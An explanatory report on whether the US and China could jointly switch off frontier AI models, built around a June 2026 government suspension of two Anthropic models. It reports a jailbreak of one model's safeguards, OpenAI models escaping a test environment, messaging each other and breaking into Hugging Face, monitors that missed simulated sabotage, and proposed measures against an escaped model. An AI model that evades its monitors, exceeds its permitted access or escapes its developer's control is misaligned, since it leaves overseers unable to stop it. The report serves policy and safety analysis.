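# Could the United States and China Shut Down Their Frontier AI Models Together, and Would Open-Weight Copies Defeat It?

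## What a joint shutdown would have to switch off

In a joint shutdown, the leading AI developers of the United States and China would stop running their most capable models at the same time, either by agreement among themselves or because both governments ordered it. This has never happened. Some researchers who fear catastrophic misuse of AI, or a loss of control over it, want governments at least to build the capacity to do it. One obstacle is that developers have already published some very capable models, which anyone can download and run.

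Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and the list changes every few months. General-purpose models can write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

### Weights, services and downloads

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a neural network, a system of simple computing units that turns a question into an answer. During training, the network makes predictions on enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which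 are chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Running the model, which is called inference, requires only the file, some software and enough accelerators.

Most American frontier developers never release their models' weights. Claude, GPT and Gemini, the model families of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed models that people use through a chat window or that software reaches through an API (a channel for requests from one program to another). Each request goes to a data centre, where accelerators hold the weights in memory and compute the answer, and only the answer is sent back. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can filter, log or refuse it, or stop answering anyone at all. However, the developer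 often does not own those machines. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. The owners could in principle switch the machines off too.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include training data and code. The developer uploads the weights to a public repository, typically Hugging Face. A user downloads them, loads them onto their own or rented accelerators, and then needs nothing more from the developer, who cannot see or refuse the user's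 requests. The user can also change the weights by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of new examples. Many licences allow all of this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute the model. Other developers attach conditions, but Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of them.

### Four acts that go by the name of shutdown

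The mildest form of shutdown is ending service to customers, which companies routinely do with old models. When Anthropic retires a model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains, the public normally loses access while the company keeps the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can make past models available again. Even a planned retirement doesn't always end public access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as that model's retirement date, yet paying users can still reach it. Ending service is easy to reverse, since the developer only has to load the weights back onto accelerators. The government-ordered suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the closest thing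 to a real trial of this kind of shutdown.

A developer that stops serving a model to customers may still run it internally, for instance to write code and run experiments. Developers also use some models internally that have never been on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about this internal use. According to Epoch AI's figures, about half of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 went to serving users and the other half to research and training. An order that only stopped OpenAI from serving users would have left the second half running and let the company use the first half for research and training too. Developers could resume internal use after a shutdown as easily as public service, and outsiders would find the return of internal use much harder to notice.

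Ending training, usually called a halt, would stop developers from making better models but could leave existing ones running. Developers save partly trained weights at intervals, so they could resume an interrupted run from the last save and would lose mainly time. Deciding what counts as training is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, which refines a model after the first big run, and from letting models compute for longer when in use (inference). A ban on big runs alone would still allow both. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, therefore treat restricting training, post-training and inference as separate powers that a government might need. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an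 international halt. They add that once dangerous models exist, controls on training matter less and controls on inference matter more.

Deleting the weights is the one step a developer cannot simply undo, but a rich developer that kept its data, code and skilled staff could train a similar, though not identical, model. Deletion is also hard to prove, because a copy could survive on a forgotten backup disk. For open-weight models, nobody can delete every copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that such models have "no undo button". Hosting sites can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a real barrier to casual users, but people who already have a copy keep it.

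Strictly, a shutdown means ending both customer access and internal use, whether or not the models are deleted. Governments could order either a shutdown or a halt without the other. A government gives up less by agreeing to something it can undo, but its rival can go back on the deal just as quickly.

### What a shutdown would be for

If the aim is to stop misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, the risk depends on the best model an attacker can still get. Turning off the strongest model achieves little if a weaker one is good enough, and the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed one by the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Shutting down only the closed models could even backfire, because people would be left with the open-weight ones, which are harder to supervise. Closed services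 come with safeguards (trained refusals, filters and monitoring), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models.

A model that acts outside human control poses a narrower problem. Every running copy of that model must stop quickly, but it doesn't matter whether another company has an equally capable model, as long as that one remains under human control. Barnett and colleagues consider the shutdown technically fairly straightforward while the model remains inside data centres. If it has spread to personal computers, they are not sure anyone could shut it down, and their ideas for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

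A joint shutdown could also aim to buy time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping on demand. Barnett and Scher expect this to lead to a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models until the field has good grounds for thinking it can continue safely, which they say might take decades of research. A shutdown with this aim succeeds if nobody, anywhere, advances the frontier for as long as the safety work takes. A secret training run would be a serious breach, but old models still running on someone's server would hardly matter, except to the extent that they help people build new ones.

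The same shutdown can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the two countries switch off all their closed frontier models for six months, but training continues and people keep running the open-weight models they have already downloaded. If the aim was to stop a closed model that was out of control, the shutdown would work, provided no copy had escaped. If the aim was to stop misuse, it would work partly at best, depending on what the open-weight models can do. If the aim was to buy time, it would fail, because continued training would have produced stronger models by the end of the six months.

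### Who would have to take part

A deal between two laboratories, one in each country, would leave most frontier models running. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an index. The strongest models from six of the developers stood as follows on 27 October 2026.

| Developer | Country | Model | Index score | Weights |
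|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | Open since 4 November |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | Open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 | Open |

Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November). The gaps between developers depend on the measure used. Google looked closer to the lead on Epoch AI's index in October, when GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were tied and Gemini 4 Argon scored only slightly lower, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

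The American list also includes Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best score of any model on one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests. Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of five American developers it counts as the top of the field, and both companies are among them. At the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory had the equivalent of about a million of Nvidia's H100 accelerators and SpaceXAI about 600,000, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. Companies with that much hardware could take the lead if the others stopped, so a deal would have to bind them too. Amazon also belongs on the list because its Ergo is, on Raschka's figures, the strongest American open-weight model.

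China has even more developers. In a *Fortune* commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, StepFun and MiniMax. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul argues that having so many developers makes China more competitive because it has "no single point of failure". Their number also means that more companies would have to comply with a shutdown.

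Gul's count is generous, because ByteDance's standout model generates video and popularity on a marketplace reflects price as well as ability. The number of developers a deal must cover depends on the capability threshold the negotiators choose. A threshold of 50 points on the October index covers only three companies, all American. Lowering it to 45 adds Moonshot, and lowering it to 30 adds DeepSeek and Z.ai. A deal meant to stop misuse should set the threshold at the weakest model that can do the harm, which may be well below the frontier.

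A shutdown in the United States and China would also not cover AI in other countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves nearly a fifth elsewhere. The French company Mistral develops its own open-weight models.

### Four conditions for success

A joint shutdown would achieve its purpose only if four things held.

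1. **The operators can switch the models off.** This has to include internal use, and every data centre that holds a running copy, whoever owns the building. Stopping a closed model that is out of control depends on this more than on anything else.

2. **Both governments agree and comply.** Each also needs some way of checking on the other, since either could restart a model, or a training run, out of sight. A shutdown meant to buy time would have to survive this for years.

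3. **Nobody outside the deal has comparable models.** Outsiders include developers in other countries, domestic companies that the terms fail to cover, and thieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

4. **Surviving copies cannot do comparable harm.** Some copies will survive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for work on society's resilience to them. What counts is how much damage those copies could do, after modification and on the hardware their holders can get, compared with the models that went dark.

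## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two strongest models for every customer worldwide because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to deny foreigners access. Most users did not get the models back until July. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model. The suspension is therefore the best evidence so far on whether operators can switch models off on demand. It also provides some evidence, much of it messy, on where users go when a model becomes unavailable.

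### From launch to cutoff

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look harmful. The classifiers were mainly meant to prevent users from accessing the model's hacking skills.

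Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round those safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what followed from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon notified Anthropic. Then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

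The 90 minutes' notice that Anthropic is often said to have had came with an informal demand, several hours before the formal order. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on 12 June and gave the company an hour and a half to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to do so. The models stayed up. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

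The cutoff time is known to the minute because a software developer was watching for it. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's announcement, describes a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order and nine hours after the first call, the script received an error message recommending an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. The technical work may well have taken less time, since Anthropic's executives were also talking to officials after they learned that the order was coming. Willison's script timed the cutoff only on Anthropic's own API, but customers could also reach Fable through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

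### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

The order did not restrict American citizens' use of either model. It barred foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees, because US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to comply immediately was to block everyone.

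Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to its clients, points out that businesses build models into internal tools, customer services and automated agents. A request from an American company's account may come from an employee in another country whom Anthropic cannot identify.

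The cutoff was therefore worldwide partly because of how Anthropic sold access. A developer that knew its users' nationalities could obey an identical order while still serving Americans, and Greenberg Traurig was already advising companies to consider checking nationality. Export control is a poor fit for a joint shutdown because it restricts who may use a model rather than stopping the model from running at all.

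### A legal basis that no court tested

The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

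Lutnick had to stretch both grounds. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Fable's users never receive its weights. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department the power over remote access that Lutnick assumed it already had. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using these grounds to demand a licence for every foreigner worldwide. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

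Four members of Congress, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order. Their letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones still in public use, had the same capability. The Next Web (2026) reported that one customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers at Spencer Fane.

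The order worked against a company that chose to obey while objecting in public. Whether it would have survived a court challenge is unknown. Anthropic had strong reasons to avoid one because it had filed to sell shares to the public and was already in litigation with the Pentagon over a separate ban on its products. Kessler seems to regard the order as a power his bureau can keep using. He told the House committee that other government departments did not have to approve such letters, and that developers now know his bureau has the tools to limit how models spread.

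### Was the reason a good one?

The official ground for the suspension was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon's jailbreak triggered the order. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

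Anthropic mainly objected that the jailbreak exposed nothing other models couldn't do. The company said that night that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It then spent two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with Amazon and the government, and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company argued that no developer can make a model resistant to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

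These findings come from the company under investigation. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, agreed with them after reading Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown it to her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. A government official said that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, according to a person familiar with its thinking. A senior official was harsher in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

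Anthropic and officials were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced so far, which was routine, while officials worried about what it might produce next, given the model's capabilities. They had no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak must be before a model should go offline. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Two rival governments planning a joint shutdown would need at least that much agreement in advance.

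The list of models includes Kimi, whose models are open-weight, so if Anthropic's tests are right, the particular behaviour that prompted the order remained freely available. That does not apply to Mythos 5's full abilities, which Anthropic describes as beyond any other model's at the time.

### The terms of return

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, after what Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense daily talks, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted partners. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but the general public still could not use Fable. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on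 both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on its own services. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds regained access slightly later.

In return, 9to5Mac reported, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, help officials draw up procedures for later releases, and tell them about any malicious use it found. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that, as a result, Fable turns away more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised government testers early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

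The government also influenced OpenAI, without issuing an order. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners and delayed the wider release until July. Delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a model people already use, but the two cases suggest that the government can quickly get American developers to restrict access to their models, one developer at a time.

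### How much of a shutdown was it?

The suspension met only half of the strict definition of a shutdown, which covers both customer access and internal use. The order restricted Anthropic's foreign staff but let its American staff keep using both models, and it did not restrict training. Willison's script could confirm that the public service had stopped, but not what Anthropic's staff were still running.

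Anthropic also kept the weights, which is why service could resume the day after the controls lifted. Its other models stayed available throughout, so a customer who lost Fable at 9:59 pm could be working with Opus 4.8 a minute later. The episode therefore provides little evidence about the disruption that would follow if every strong model were shut down at once. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable, which had been on sale for less than four days, though adoption was fast. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Fable had reached 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 on the software company's gateway, which passes requests from applications to AI models.

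Above all, only one government acted. China wasn't asked to do anything, and the Chinese developer Z.ai took commercial advantage by releasing a new model, GLM-5.2, and telling the public that frontier intelligence should not "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the suspension. Analysts told Gordon that foreign governments and companies would now more seriously consider using models from outside the United States or building their own. If they do, a shutdown by one country makes the next one harder, because more developers will be outside that country's control.

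### Where the users went

The most detailed account of what users did is *Quantitative Analysis*, an article based on data from the OpenRouter marketplace. It counts the tokens (fragments of text, typically a short word or part of one) that users sent to each developer's models. It concludes that Anthropic lost share and that GLM, Z.ai's family of models, gained the most.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June | Change, second to fourth week (points) |
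|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 11.3% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

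The zeros are wrong, apparently because the weekly row counts only GLM-5.2, which was not on OpenRouter until 16 June. The article's daily figures show that GLM-5.1, the previous model in the family, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or roughly 1.8% of OpenRouter's traffic in the first week and 1.3% in the second. With GLM-5.1 included, GLM's share rose from 1.3% to about 7%, still a large jump.

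Anthropic's decline also looks overstated, because the early percentages seem slightly inflated. The eight developers' shares add up to almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves nothing for anyone else on a marketplace with 446 models, but to only 95% in the last. Anthropic's share of these eight developers' traffic fell from 20.7% to about 18.5%.

Even that drop may have had little to do with the suspension. MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic did, and DeepSeek, Tencent and Google also lost some, though no government had suspended their models. Anthropic's traffic fell by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Even without Fable, that was more than the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before the launch. This is consistent with many users going back to Anthropic's older models, though the data don't track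 individual customers.

The timing of GLM's rise is more telling, but the sources disagree about the dates. *Quantitative Analysis* puts the release of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, "exactly one day after Fable 5 was banned", but its daily table lists the announcement on 16 June and the publication of the weights on 17 June. Gordon describes the model as already released by Monday 15 June. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, resolves most of the disagreement by reporting that Z.ai gave the model to subscribers of its paid coding plan on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* also say the files appeared on Hugging Face on 16 June. The first release therefore came one day after the suspension, and the open weights came four days after it.

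For three full days, 13 to 15 June, Fable was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. If the suspension alone had been driving people to Z.ai, the older GLM-5.1 should have gained traffic. It handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens on those days, below its usual 63 billion. The first two days were a weekend, but Monday's traffic was also below usual. Traffic to the GLM family jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June and 600 billion the next day.

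A new model this good would probably have drawn users in any month. Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models at its release, and Willison found most hosts charging $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for recent versions of Claude Opus. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, four months before anyone lost access to Fable. The suspension may still have helped Z.ai by giving it a sales pitch and making customers nervous about relying on one supplier, but that effect can't be separated from the launch's in June's figures.

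OpenRouter's data is also unusual because it covers developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, and leaves out people who use Claude through Anthropic's website or a company subscription. On Vercel's gateway, Anthropic had 32% of June's tokens, far more than on OpenRouter. Its share of spending there was 61%, down from 65% in May but similar to April's, even though Fable was unavailable for more than half of June. GLM-5.2's daily volume on Vercel rose about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month, but it started from almost nothing and ranked eleventh in the final week.

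Users who tried GLM-5.2 in June kept using GLM models after Fable came back. By late summer Z.ai was handling about 570 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, up from about 330 billion at the end of June. OpenRouter's total traffic had also grown, so Z.ai's share was still around 7%.

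## Switching off every closed frontier model in both countries

In June 2026 one company switched off two models, and every other strong model kept running. A joint shutdown would have to switch off models at half a dozen or more developers on one day, and would also involve the clouds that host the models and the governments that use them. Most of the work would fall on the American side, because the three closed models at the top of October's index are all American. The three Chinese models below them are open-weight, so other companies could still host them if their developers closed their own services. That may change. In the opinion piece *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users.

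### Who holds each switch

Developers, cloud companies and government agencies each control part of the system. The restart times below are rough estimates based on how developers host and store models. They cover only the technical work, not the time needed to get permission to restart, which was more than two weeks in June.

| What has to stop | Who controls the switch | How soon it could run again |
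|---|---|---|
| Customer access | The developer | Minutes if the model is still loaded, hours if not |
| Copies on partner clouds | The developer and the cloud company | Hours to days |
| Internal agents and research | The developer alone | Minutes to hours |
| Government and military installations | The agency, perhaps with the developer's help | Whenever the agency chooses |
| Stored weights and backups | The developer and anyone else who holds a copy | Hours from a stored copy, weeks or months if the developer has to retrain |

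A developer can end customers' access while keeping the model loaded on its accelerators, or it can stop the model from running for anyone. Ending access is quicker to reverse. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, lists ending user access and stopping inference as separate abilities that a company would need to have.

If developers shut down their models at different hours, customers and their automated software will move to the services still running, and the last company to stop will gain business from the others. Each company therefore has a reason to go last, which is an argument for a single deadline.

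A strong AI system runs across many computers, so it has no single off switch, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explained in September 2026. Some of those computers belong to cloud companies that sell access to the model themselves, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude, and these companies would have to stop serving it too. As data centre owners, they can also cut off the servers if a developer refuses to act or has lost control. Barnett and colleagues give data-centre controls their top grade for readiness, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. They give software-based controls their bottom grade, though they describe all these grades as preliminary. Cutting power to a whole building could also shut down ordinary software for banks and hospitals, so the owner would need to know which machines hold the model.

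The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, given Amazon's part in the Fable affair. They would not be neutral, because Amazon and Google develop their own models and Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei both develop models and sell cloud computing, so a single company can often shut off both a model and the computing it runs on.

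The best evidence on stopping internal use comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 several of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. That August, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. According to Paubox's *OpenAI strengthens safety controls after model targeted Hugging Face*, OpenAI also paused internal work on its forthcoming Astra model on 7 August and had not resumed it by 18 August.

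A leading developer can therefore stop much of its own research for weeks, at considerable cost and without a government order. But OpenAI itself chose what to stop and when to resume it, and it continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Outsiders know about the pause mainly because OpenAI announced it.

Government installations may be the hardest to include. The Cairo Review describes Claude as already part of classified American systems, and cites reports that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If an agency runs a model on its own secure machines, the developer may have no way to switch it off. The government would then have to enforce the shutdown on itself, and its rival could not see whether it had. The Trump administration has shown little interest in restricting its own use. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by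 the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a policy of seeking unrestricted access for the government while limiting access for people abroad. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are as deeply involved with their country's military. If they are not, the United States would have more military AI to switch off, but secrecy could also explain the lack of evidence.

A shutdown can leave the stored weights intact. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve them, along with its operating records, after an emergency order. Investigators could then study what went wrong, and the company could restore the service later. OpenAI's quarantine also keeps the weights but limits who can load them. For a joint shutdown, each developer would also need a full list of its copies, including those on partner clouds and in backups.

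### Emergency brakes

The emergency shutdown procedures that developers have built so far are for a narrower case, an AI agent that misbehaves inside their own systems. At OpenAI, a monitoring system reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and pages researchers and security engineers when the model does something dangerous or clearly against its instructions. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so an undecided team should end up stopping. OpenAI eventually wants a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person.

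The 30 minutes start only when someone gets the alert. In late May, before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company began stopping the test runs on 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, but it suggests that the delay came from noticing and reporting the problem rather than from stopping the runs.

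Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. According to Axios, a risk report on the older Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test of the company's monitoring against 40 simulated attacks. Over ten trials, the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. MuleSoft, a business-software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch to organisations that use AI agents. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

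An order would trigger a joint shutdown, so it would not depend on detecting misbehaviour. It could still use much of what these brakes require: staff on call, a record of what is running where, and clear rules about who may stop or restart a run. None of the brakes Axios describes stops all of a developer's models at once, so companies would need to plan and rehearse that separately.

If a model has already escaped its developer's control, turning off the known copies may not be enough. In the appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of emergency measure:

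- **Finding the model.** Authorities would work out which hardware it is running on, for instance by tracing its internet address. Tools that recognise AI-written text might help. The appendix warns that the search could prove effectively impossible.
- **Slowing its spread.** Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms would check that their customers are real, identified people. Security teams would look for weaknesses in computer systems beforehand, and public campaigns would ask people not to help the model.
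- **Last-resort shutdown.** Authorities would switch off the machines in data centres that hold the model. If it has spread to personal computers, the suggestions for research go beyond power cuts to cyber weapons and electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area.
- **Circuit breakers.** Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have fail-safes to stop an AI failure from spreading through them.

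The list is an early sketch, and Barnett and colleagues did not test any of it. For closed models still in known data centres, switching off the machines that hold them would be enough, with circuit breakers for systems that might fail without the AI. The drastic options show how much easier it is to act before a model spreads.

### American law

No American statute was written to let the government switch off every frontier model. The fastest existing route is the kind of export-control letter the Commerce Department used in June, which it could send to every developer on the same day. But those letters restrict only foreigners, so the next one might leave Americans with full access. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, which could help it distinguish foreign users from Americans. Rozenshtein (2026)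 points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law fits weights better than it fits use of a running model. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, including some of the people who might fix the problem.

Another possible authority is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an emergency law that lets the president restrict transactions in response to a threat that comes largely from abroad. Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* counts it among the more promising existing powers, but an analysis in Lawfare, an online legal publication, dismisses it as a basis for making American companies submit to government review. That use would require a stretched reading of the law, which courts would probably reject. The Act might fit a shutdown aimed at foreign hackers better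 than one aimed at an American model out of control in an American data centre.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president broad power to direct industry for national defence, mainly to get things made. Another Lawfare article explains that, in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the question was whether the Act could force the company to supply Claude without its usual restrictions, or even to retrain it. President Biden used the Act to require testing of AI models in a 2023 order, which President Trump rescinded in 2025. Ordering companies to stop offering a product would stretch the Act further. The Act might be more useful for a voluntary shutdown. Competitors who agreed to withdraw their best products could face antitrust claims, and the Act gives companies a defence against such claims when they carry out certain agreements the government has approved.

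A licensing system would have made a shutdown simpler, since the government could suspend the licences, but the United States did not adopt one in 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before release. HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it remained unclear which models the framework covered.

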